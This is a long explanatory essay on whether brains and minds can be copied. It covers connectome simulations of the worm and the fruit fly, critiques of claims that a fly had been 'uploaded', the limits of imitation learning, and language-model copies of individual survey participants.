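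Watching the animal is often not enough, because several models may fit the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to intervene too, such as by using light to switch chosen neurons on or off and checking whether the model responds as the animal does. The drug in the one-neuron example similarly distinguished two cells that fired at the same rate. Recording every neuron in a mammalian brain will probably remain extremely difficult, so the plan is to learn from small animals how to predict what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, then apply this to larger brains. This may not work for human cells that have no close counterpart in a fish or a fly.

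Finally, useful work doesn't require an exact replica. Hanson would be satisfied with copies that performed like people on mild drugs, and such copies could do without the milk reflex. But it is hard to know in advance which omissions are harmless. For example, a copy that lacks gene activity lasting for hours might be unable to resume in the afternoon what it was working on in the morning, even though such activity may look irrelevant to an office job.

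### Porcelain and mainframes

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, doubt that anyone can reverse engineer a mind, so they would also reject Byrnes's preferred route. They compare two historical cases. Europeans had admired Chinese porcelain for centuries before the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. The Soviet Union and its allies set out in 1967 to clone IBM's System/360 computers and produced their first machine by 1971.

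Success meant something different in each case. Imitation porcelain had to match the original's properties, such as whiteness and translucency, and a near miss suggested that a small change in the recipe might work. The cloned computers had to run IBM's programs, but their internal design could be quite different, and some combined features not found together in any IBM model. When a clone fails to run a program, its builders learn that something is wrong but not necessarily what to change, a complaint Byrnes also makes about brain models.

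Guest and her colleagues think neuroscientists confuse the two kinds of copying. They call the mind a computer, but then judge a model by how closely its activity correlates with brain recordings, as if comparing two pieces of porcelain. The potters and the computer engineers also had help from espionage, and the engineers had IBM's documentation, but nobody designed the brain, so no plans for it exist.

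The warning about correlations is sound, because two systems can show similar activity but compute in different ways. But an emulation has to match the original's internal steps as well as its outputs, and these two requirements are consistent. Guest and colleagues also quote an engineer who wrote in 1985 that a microprocessor "probably cannot be reproduced from a specimen". The Visual6502 team has since reproduced one from a specimen in software, but they already knew what all the parts did, whereas neuroscientists are still finding new kinds of parts in the brain.

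### How the brain compares with the systems people have copied

The brain does not clearly meet any of the five conditions for copying a whole without a theory of it. Researchers can identify neurons and synapses in a scan, but they don't know whether astrocytes or the gene activity inside a cell also count as parts. They need a model of each type of cell, and a model that ignores a cell's history over the last few hours may be wrong. They can test a copy of a fly in detail, but they could test a copy of a particular person only against recordings they made before the scan. Whether small errors are harmless or disastrous depends on the circuit.

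The interactions between neurons are probably the biggest obstacle to copying a brain. Unlike the transistors in the 6502 microprocessor, neurons affect one another through chemicals that drift between cells or travel in the blood, and a wiring map doesn't show where those chemicals go or what they do.

A copier would therefore have to understand how each type of cell responds, over hours as well as milliseconds, and all the important ways cells influence one another. This is still component-level understanding, as Hanson says, but far more of it than his comparison with an artificial ear suggests. Byrnes has not shown that copiers also need a theory of every circuit, but they do need to know what the main circuits are supposed to do, if only to recognise mistakes. For example, a mother's oxytocin neurons fire together in the milk reflex, and a modeller who had never heard of the reflex could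 fail to notice that firing one by one in a simulation was an error.

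## What have attempts to copy a worm's and a fly's nervous system shown?

Researchers have complete wiring maps of the nervous systems of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, but nobody has made a faithful emulation of either. The attempts still give some idea of how much researchers can reproduce from the wiring alone, and how easily people can mistake a lifelike animation for a copied brain.

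### The worm

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons, which they had traced through thousands of electron microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the map cost about $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total. Forty years later, nobody can use the map to reproduce the worm's behavior on a computer.

In 2014 Timothy Busbice, a programmer who worked with the open-science project OpenWorm, connected a program based on the worm's wiring to a Lego robot. Each simulated neuron added up its inputs and fired if the total was high enough. A sonar sensor took the place of the worm's nose, and the motor neurons set the speed of the wheels. The robot backed away from walls, but a few lines of ordinary code can make a robot do the same, so this was hardly evidence that the program worked like a worm. Even so,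 journalists announced that a worm's mind was now in a robot.

One difficulty is that most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the wiring map doesn't show how much a change in one neuron affects the next. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton measured these effects directly. They bred worms whose neurons glowed when active and could be activated with a pulse of light. Then they activated one neuron at a time and watched the others in the worm's head, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons.

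The results did not match predictions from the wiring. Some neurons quickly affected others they weren't directly connected to, apparently by releasing signalling molecules that drift between cells. In mutant worms that can't release these molecules normally, some of the effects disappeared. The measured map also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Part of the mismatch may come from the simple rules used to turn synapse counts into predictions. But the drifting molecules pose the same kind of problem as oxytocin in the milk reflex, and they appeared throughout the head of one of the simplest animals biologists study.

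The best recent models fill some of the gaps with other data. In 2024 a team in Beijing published a simulated worm with 136 neurons modelled in detail and a soft body with 96 muscles that moves through simulated fluid. The team adjusted the connection strengths until the neurons' activity rose and fell together much as in recordings from living worms. The model zigzags towards food, as a real worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models of this kind reproduce "specific behaviors". A real worm also lays eggs, sleeps and learns to avoid harmful bacteria.

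### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm's, but modellers have had more success with it, partly because biologists already know what many of its cell types do. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult brain. It contains nearly every neuron, and all of them follow the same two equations:

20 × dv/dt = −52 − v + g

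5 × dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, g is the input it has recently received, and time is in milliseconds. The voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52 unless the input pushes it away, and the input soon fades. If the voltage passes −45, the neuron fires a spike, returns to −52 and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches each receiving neuron 1.8 milliseconds later and changes its g by 0.275 times the number of synapses between the two neurons. The change is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them.

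According to the equations, one spike through one synapse raises a neuron's voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. So about 160 excitatory synapses would have to deliver a spike at the same moment, or fewer synapses would have to deliver several spikes each in quick succession.

Shiu and colleagues were free to choose only one number in their model of the fly, which they set to 0.275 so that activating the sugar sensors would fire a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Changing this number by 30 percent made little difference. The model has no hormones, no electrical junctions between cells and no spontaneous activity, and its sugar-detecting and touch-detecting cells differ only in their wiring.

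The model nevertheless made good predictions. When the researchers activated its simulated sugar sensors, most of the neurons that fired were ones that respond to sugar in living flies and that flies need to start feeding. They also activated other neurons in the model to predict which would make a fly extend its proboscis, then tested those predictions by using light to activate the same types of cell in living flies. The model correctly predicted that bitter tastes would counteract sweet ones, and it identified a small circuit that makes the fly groom its antennae. Experiments confirmed most of the predictions. Futurism reports that the model predicted motor behaviour with "95 percent accuracy", but the model had no body, so it could predict only which neurons would fire and what a fly would probably do as a result.

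In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) investigated how much of the wiring the feeding response needs. He first repeated the original simulation with his own software and got almost the same result, with the motor neuron firing 66.5 spikes per second compared with 67.0 in the published model. He then used two newer connectomes, one from a female fly and one from a male, that cover both the brain and the nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord).

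When he shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, the motor neuron fired at least about as fast as before. It stopped firing when he shuffled connections between types, and stopped or nearly stopped when he kept the connections and shuffled only the numbers of synapses. A copy could therefore get some individual partners wrong and still produce this response, but its synapse counts would have to be fairly accurate.

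### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit, grooms itself and eats banana. Dots arranged in the shape of a fly's brain light up next to it. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and the claim reached millions of people. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said it had connected a complete emulation of the brain to a virtual body.

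The system joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body that researchers in Switzerland had built from scans of real flies. It runs in a loop:

1. Something happens to the virtual fly, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The program reads the activity of a few *descending neurons*, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and converts it into a command such as "walk forward", "turn left", "groom" or "feed".
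4. Ready-made controllers in the virtual body carry out the command, which changes what the fly senses next.

Eon's staff picked the descending neurons by hand, using one type for forward speed and two for steering. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such signals into leg movements. Eon's fly had no nerve cord, and the controllers supplied the order of the steps and the angle of every joint. The brain model only chose among a few actions. Critics pointed out that a very simple script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have done that too, and the video would have looked much the same.

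Srinivas Turaga, who builds connectome models at the Janelia Research Campus, made a related objection in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's was more accurate because the company hadn't published the details. Accounts also differ on how Eon joined the parts together. The Transmitter says it used machine learning, while others describe links that its staff chose by hand.

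Eon Systems was more careful in its technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". The post compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which can be used to predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. It also says that the activity in the visual system, which takes up much of the video, was "somewhat decorative". Andregg later said that he didn't think of uploading as all or nothing. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

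The comparison with a car is reasonable if the aim is to predict where a fly will walk, but a copy of only the steering wheel and pedals wouldn't count as a copy of the car. If uploading comes in degrees, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, though nobody called it one.

Eon's fly may not count as even a minimal brain emulation. The Decoder reports that it has just over 125,000 neurons, or about 90 percent of the brain, which is borderline. A minimal emulation must also give different types of cell different properties, which Eon's fly doesn't do if it uses Shiu's neurons unchanged. Shiu co-wrote the 2025 survey that set out this standard.

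### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington released a model they called the digital sphinx. It has the virtual body of a fly and the connectome of a worm. It walks like a real fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination.

A worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons. The sphinx walks because of how the team connected the worm's nervous system to the fly's body. The body has 148 sensors for the position and movement of its legs and other parts. The team randomly assigned their signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and activity spread through the simulated worm neurons according to the connectome. An artificial neural network, called the decoder, then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints.

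The team trained only the decoder, using *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries many variations and gradually favours those that score higher. The score measured how closely the movements matched recordings of real flies.

The worm's wiring only has to respond in enough different ways to what the legs are doing. The decoder can then learn which mixture of these responses should move which joint. Brunton thinks a randomly connected network would have done just as well. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that a network of 300 neurons has enough randomness "that you can map it to fly legs".

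Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence of a copied brain when a trained program connects the brain to the body. Even if the system includes a real connectome, this is behaviour copying, because training continues until the outputs look right, whatever happens inside. Eon's links between brain and body may have been hand-made rather than trained, but there too, much of the skill was outside the brain model.

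### Scrambling the wires

Cowley suggested asking whether a randomly connected connectome could produce the same behaviour. Researchers can test this with a *rewired control*, a network with the same general statistics as the real connectome but scrambled connections. For example, if neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, a program swaps the ends so that A connects to D and C to B. It repeats this with other pairs until little of the original pattern remains. Each neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs and stays excitatory or inhibitory, but its partners are random. If the rewired network does as well as the real one, the specific wiring wasn't responsible for the result.

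In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used such a control on a system with trained parts. They kept the fly brain's wiring fixed but trained the links to the body and a set of numbers describing each neuron. On the sharpest turn, the simulated fly's heading was off by 8.3 degrees on average, compared with 13.6 degrees with rewired connections and 13.9 with an ordinary artificial neural network. The model with the real wiring also learned faster. So the fly's wiring seems to suit a fly's body, which Brunton's experiment could not have shown because it included no fly wiring.

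But the rewired fly could also walk and turn. Jin and colleagues treated the neurotransmitter glutamate as excitatory, although it usually inhibits in flies, so many connections in their model probably had the wrong sign. The real wiring still helped, even when they ignored the number of synapses in each connection. This suggests that the training relied on the broad layout of the connections, and gives little reason to think that signals moved through the network as they do in a fly.

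In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) tested more generally which properties of a network depend on its exact wiring, without training it. He compared a model of 2,825 neurons from a fly larva with 1,000 rewired versions. The overall strength and variety of responses were nearly the same in both. But when he stimulated only a few input neurons, activity stayed within a fifth of the network with the real wiring and spread to two thirds of the rewired ones. In this model, the exact wiring mainly affects where signals go. Therianos did not compare the model with recordings from larvae, so it is unknown whether signals spread the same way in the real animal.

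### An untrained fly in a body

The clearest way to test the wiring is to leave the model untrained. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues built a network of 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly. They took the neurons' properties unchanged from Shiu's model.

Before giving the network a body, the researchers tested 15 pathways with known roles. They decided in advance that a pathway would pass if stimulating its first neurons affected the target as expected and the effect vanished in a rewired network. Seven passed. In one test, stimulating sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that move the proboscis, and adding a bitter signal suppressed that response. In another, the researchers stimulated a set of visual neurons that detect approaching objects. These neurons supply 6.5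 percent of the input to the *giant fibre*, the neuron that triggers an escape jump, and stimulating them made it fire about 45 times a second.

In this model, a pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of its target's input. The sugar sensors on the fly's legs supply only 0.02 percent of the input to the proboscis neuron, and stimulating them had no effect. A real fly extends its proboscis when it steps in sugar, so it must have some way of strengthening this signal that the model lacks.

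Other failures were easier to explain. In a real fly, the giant fibre connects to the jumping muscle's motor neuron partly through an electrical junction. The connectome doesn't record this junction, so the signal stopped there in the model. When the team added a connection by hand to stand in for the junction, the motor neuron responded.

Steering also went wrong. A real fly turns towards the side where a descending neuron called DNa02 is active, because the neuron shortens the strides of the legs on that side. In the model, DNa02 made the leg neurons on its own side more active, so the virtual fly turned away from that side. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so DNa02 had no leg activity to reduce.

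When the researchers added a little random background activity, DNa02 reduced activity on its own side as it should, though on the left it missed the pass mark by 0.004 spikes per second. DNa02 and another steering pathway still count among the seven successes because the criterion the team had written down was more leg activity on the stimulated side. It would be fairer to count five successes.

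The model differed most from a real fly in its sense of smell. When a fly smells something, 5 to 10 percent of its *Kenyon cells* respond. These cells belong to the *mushroom body*, a part of the brain that learns about smells. Each smell activates a different few of them, so the fly can learn to avoid one smell and not another. In the model, 68 percent of the Kenyon cells responded to either of two test smells, mostly the same cells each time, and 67 percent were still firing after the smell had gone.

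The cause was a loop between two groups of cells that excite each other. In the animal, much of this excitation seems to pass through electrical junctions, and inhibition usually outweighs it. The model treated every synapse in the loop as fully excitatory, so the activity kept itself going. When Minnick and colleagues cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent, a typical smell activated about 7 percent of the Kenyon cells. They chose 15 percent because it made the model match earlier experiments on living flies. Someone copying an unfamiliar brain would not know that 68 percent was wrong or which synapses to weaken.

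### What the 95 percent shows

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to the NeuroMechFly body and let 20 simulated flies search nine arenas for 32 odour sources behind walls. The flies reached 95 percent of the sources on average, compared with 18 percent with a rewired network and 11 percent without the mushroom body. These results look like strong evidence that the real wiring can support navigation.

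However, a rule that the researchers wrote by hand did the steering. It can be summarised as

turn = valence × (odour on the left − odour on the right)

where a positive turn is to the left. The *valence* is a single number from the network. It measures the balance between the mushroom-body cells that drive approach and those that drive avoidance, and it was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the rewired network. If the valence is large and positive, the rule steers the fly to the odour whatever else is going on in the brain. The flies could therefore find food even though these runs used the network in which most Kenyon cells fire at every smell.

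Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the rule limits their conclusions. When they fixed the valence at 1.44 in a simpler arena, flies without a mushroom body reached all three sources, and rewired flies reached an average of 2.55.

Muñoz Arias rebuilt the whole system from the paper. His flies reached 22.8 of the 32 sources, compared with 30.25 in the original, so he missed his own target for a faithful reconstruction. The real wiring again did far better than the rewired network. With the odour rule switched off, the flies reached 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the valence fixed at 1, they reached 23.5 with the real wiring, 22.9 with the rewired network and 24.8 without the mushroom body. When he ran the same test on the male fly's connectome and rescaled the valence for each network, flies with the rewired network did better than those with the real wiring.

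The connectome therefore contributed one number, and the scrambled wiring failed because it made that number too small. Scrambling the wiring can only test what the network passes to the body, which in this case was hardly anything. The test would have been much more informative if the neurons themselves had made the fly turn.

An experiment on learning also worked only after a correction. The team weakened the outputs of active Kenyon cells while a simulated fly was smelling an odour, roughly as an unpleasant experience does in a real fly. The valence fell to −0.33, and the fly turned away from the odour afterwards. But punishing the fly with no odour present had nearly the same effect, because most of the Kenyon cells were firing anyway. A model with the wrong internal state can therefore behave correctly in one test and fail the next. With the synapses weakened to correct this, flies learned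 to avoid the odour only if it was present during the punishment.

Muñoz Arias also let the male and female connectomes control their bodies more directly. Feeding worked, and the leg resisted when he pushed one of its joints. This reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. But neither connectome could hold the body up or coordinate six legs, and the fly tipped over. In free flight it lost its balance within a quarter of a second. Like Eon, he had to add controllers to make it walk or fly properly, though he labelled every one.

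### Rhythm and coordination

Walking requires the legs to move in a steady rhythm and opposing muscles to alternate. At each joint, extensor muscles straighten the leg and flexor muscles bend it, and if both pull at once the leg goes stiff. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied rhythm and alternation separately in the leg circuits of two male flies. Each fly's circuit had about 10,000 neurons.

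The researchers stimulated a pair of neurons that makes a real fly start walking and recorded the simulated motor neurons. For each of 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups, they calculated the correlation between extensor and flexor activity and reversed its sign, so a pair scores 1 if the two groups alternate perfectly and −1 if they are always active together. A pair scores 0 if either group was barely active. They did not train any connections, but for each network, real or rewired, they tried 132 combinations of three overall settings and kept the one with the best coordination.

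Many rewired networks had a stronger rhythm than the real ones, as expected, because networks with a lot of feedback oscillate easily. But none coordinated the muscles as well. In one fly, the real wiring scored 0.31 for coordination and the best of 40 rewired networks scored 0.15. In the other, the real wiring scored 0.17 and the best of 30 rewired networks scored 0.08.

The difference comes from an arrangement that the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago. Neurons that excite one muscle group also tend to inhibit the opposing group, usually through another neuron. Guan and colleagues found this arrangement in both flies and in none of the rewired networks.

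The team then tested it by swapping inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons while keeping each neuron's total excitation and inhibition nearly the same. In the first fly, the coordination score fell from 0.31 to −0.08, so opposing muscles now tended to pull together, but the rhythm was as strong as before. Swapping inputs within a muscle group did little harm. Coordination collapsed in the same way in the second fly, though the experiment missed some of the criteria the team had set in advance.

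This is better evidence for the wiring than the navigation result, because no hand-written rule came between the neurons and the score. But the effect is modest. A score of 0.31 is far from perfect alternation, mainly because only 9 of the 20 pairs contributed, most of them at the joint where the leg meets the body. The model also had no body or feedback from the legs, and the result depends on treating glutamate as inhibitory. In earlier simulations that treated it as excitatory, as Jin and colleagues did, the real wiring no longer outperformed some of the rewired networks.

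Muñoz Arias got a different result for rhythm. In his simulations, shuffling the numbers of synapses eliminated the leg rhythm, and shuffling partners within cell types weakened it unless he kept each leg's circuit separate. One likely reason for the different results is that the two studies scrambled the wiring in different ways. Another is that Guan and colleagues searched for good settings for every rewired network, while Muñoz Arias kept the settings that suited the real one. A rewired network may need different settings to oscillate, so without a new search it can fail for reasons that have little to do with its wiring.

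A model may also need very few neurons to produce a rhythm. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 148 neurons are enough in another simulation of fly walking. The search for this circuit always keeps the neurons that receive the input and those that drive the muscles, so most of the circuit stays the same when the task changes. But of the 11 other neurons it kept for at least one of two tasks, it kept only 3 for both. So even a perfect walking rhythm would be evidence about only a small part of the nervous system.

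### What the modellers are missing

The fly models depend on maps that don't agree with one another. In the connectome that Minnick and colleagues used, a Kenyon cell has about 37 outgoing synapses on average, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly's brain. The software probably missed many of them. In Muñoz Arias's simulations, signals from the halteres, the small balancing organs behind the wings, made the male's wings beat hard enough to lift it, but the female's wings stopped. The difference could come from the flies' sex, individual variation or the reconstructions, and he could not tell which because he had only one fly of each sex.

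Computing power is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can simulate an insect's entire nervous system, and that large clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, though with very simple neurons. At that scale, the bottleneck is memory and communication between processors rather than processing speed.

Modellers still mainly lack data on how the parts behave. Most models leave out neuromodulators, and more experiments like Randi's are needed because recordings alone often fit several models. Complete wiring maps of larger brains are becoming feasible, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will be able to record only a small share of the neurons in those brains for the foreseeable future. Nobody can yet reliably infer what the other neurons do.

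The field also has no agreed test of success. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, as well as predictions of activity. Such a test would have made it easier to judge Eon's fly in March 2026.

Researchers also don't yet know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list electrical junctions, particular proteins, neuromodulators and the brain's support cells among the candidates. The fly experiments suggest that the answer varies between circuits. A crude model of the feeding circuit works without any of these details, the escape jump needs an electrical junction, and steering needs background activity. Minnick and colleagues propose adding the missing details one at a time and repeating the same tests after each addition, which is possible in the fly because biologists know what many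 of its neurons do.

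## Can a mind be copied from its behaviour alone?

The digital sphinx had a worm's wiring but walked like a fly, because Brunton's team had trained its decoder to match recordings of real flies. Lifelike behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a brain has been copied faithfully, but someone who only wants a machine that behaves like the original might not need the wiring at all.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues in a comment under *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that a system's inputs and outputs indirectly encode the computation that connects them. He therefore expects a neural network trained on enough of them to recover at least part of that computation. "No neuroscience required, strictly speaking," he writes, though he thinks neuroscience would help in choosing the network's layout. He agrees with Byrnes that a model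 built up from receptors and proteins would be far too complex and resource-intensive.

Cannell would start with mice. Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, attach more sensors to the mice, and build a detailed simulation of the laboratory. They would then train a network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like a real one. Later, they would train a second network to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. Because the second stage uses brain scans, only the first tests whether behaviour is enough to copy a mind.

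Engineers already train small networks (students) to copy the outputs of large ones (teachers), a method called *distillation*. Shown a photo, a teacher might give a probability of 90 percent to "cat", 9 percent to "dog" and 1 percent to "lorry". The student can learn more from these numbers than from the single answer "cat", and it sometimes picks up traits of the teacher that nobody can see in the training examples. Engineers can also put millions of questions to the teacher. A person would give the student less to learn from, because people usually give one answer to each question and soon get tired.

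Cannell argues that networks trained on captioned pictures have partly distilled the visual systems of the people who wrote the captions. That is plausible, but the networks may recover only a small part of those systems. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed image-recognition networks a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People saw a cat, while the networks tended to answer "elephant". The networks had learned to match people's answers on ordinary photos by relying on different evidence, and the difference showed only on an unusual picture.

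### What a diary leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on a diary as their example of a simulation. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, they expect it to make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. They explain that a diary contains far less information than it would take to specify its writer's brain.

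By a rough calculation, a person's writing contains far less information than a description of their synapses would. Someone who writes 300 words a day for 50 years produces about 5.5 million words, or 55 million bits at a generous 10 bits per word. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so recording a single bit about each would take nearly two million times as many bits.

This overstates the problem, because a copy doesn't need the right value for every synapse. The lobster simulations showed that very different settings can produce the same rhythm, and much of what a brain does is common to all people. A language model has also learned from other people's writing what childhoods tend to be like. But if the diarist once got lost at a fair and never told anyone, the model can't recover that day from what it knows about other childhoods, and that knowledge will only make the invented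 memory more convincing.

### Why imitators drift

A copy that acts in the world has a further problem, because its actions determine what it sees next. In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest way to train such a copy, engineers record an expert's situations and actions, then train a network to predict the action from the situation. If a network trained to drive this way lets the car drift slightly to the left, it receives a view of the road that the expert never had, so it has no example of how to steer back.

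In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a wrong action in situations the expert would encounter, and T the number of steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the network's extra cost over the whole task is at most

ε × T²

The square comes from the worst case, in which one mistake ruins every step that follows. The chance of a first mistake at each step is about ε, and on average about half the steps remain, so the expected number of wrong steps is about εT²/2. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10 and this worst case produces about 5 wrong steps. With 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is uninformative because no network can get more than 1,000 steps wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore caps the bound at the number of steps.

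The expert can help by correcting the network's own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, which does this in a loop:

1. The network acts, and the program records the situations it gets into.
2. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken.
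3. The engineers add these examples to the training data and train the network again.

If the network's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself is ε, its extra cost is at most

u × ε × T

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. But if a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, even the expert can't recover. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in the racing game *Super Tux Kart* and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

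To copy a person like this, engineers would need that person to say what they would have done in the situations the copy got into. The person who wrote an old diary may no longer be alive, and living people don't always predict their own actions correctly.

Drift isn't always so severe. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert can grow only in proportion to the task's length, T, even without further help from the expert. The result requires a particular measure of training error, a single network for all steps that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall didn't grow when the task was longer. But people don't always do the same thing in the same situation,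 and for experts who vary, the shortfall can again grow with the square of T unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

Movement is harder to copy than text. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), an imitating network's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when its actions can take any value, such as the force at a joint, but at most polynomially when it chooses from a fixed list of options, such as words. An error that doubles at every step grows about a millionfold in 20 steps.

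Engineers can reduce this by having the network commit to several moves at a time or by collecting demonstrations from a wider range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. Committing to several moves seems to help because the network then chooses its actions from slightly older observations. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), networks that simply used delayed observations did about as well. But if the thing the network controls is itself unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in errors. A copy that only writes letters is therefore much easier to make than one that can also ride a bicycle.

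### Copying the wrong cause

Giving an imitator more information can make it worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the road, while the other also sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the network that sees the light has learned to brake when it is on. When that network drives by itself, the light stays off, so the network doesn't brake for pedestrians.

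De Haan and colleagues call this mistake *causal misidentification*, and others call it *causal confusion*. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) traces it to a common cause, since a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. A model trained to copy a doctor from her notes could make a similar mistake. If she always writes "discussed side effects" after deciding to prescribe a drug, the model might learn to prescribe whenever it sees those words.

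De Haan and colleagues also cite a real example from another team, which trained two networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one network could see the car's recent path, and it was better at predicting driving it hadn't seen in training. But when driving, it covered about half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Checking predictions against new recordings of the original, the obvious way to test a copy, would therefore have led to choosing the worse driver.

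An experimenter can tell a cause from a mere correlate by intervening, for example by switching on the brake light and seeing whether the driver brakes. Each feature of the scene either influences the expert or doesn't, so 20 features allow 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of causes. De Haan and colleagues narrow these down by asking the expert what to do in situations where policies based on different combinations disagree most, or by running those policies and seeing which succeed.

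### Copies of real people

Researchers have also tried to copy particular people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on everything from their childhoods to their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments, and repeated these tasks two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model the information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. They have since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

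The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The model had to predict the person's answers without access to them.

| Source of the predicted answers | Share that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
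| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

In the 2024 version, the copies were 85 percent as accurate as the participants were when they answered again. The best copy that relies only on the interview and surveys now scores 92 percent on the same scale. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 percent, so this copy covers about two thirds of the distance between that crude method and the participants' own consistency, which is a more informative measure than the 92 percent alone.

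The copies did worse at predicting what people did with money in the games, such as how much of a sum they shared with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for copies that had only demographics and 0.28 for a method that predicted the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 from one session to the next. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake.

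The details in the interviews also mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, and the model could reasonably infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a rough description of the person, which the model supplements with what it has learned about people in general.

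Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built copies, or "digital twins", of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. Then they ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share an article or apply for a job. If a person answered 5 on a 7-point scale and the twin answered 6, the twin would score 0.833 for accuracy.

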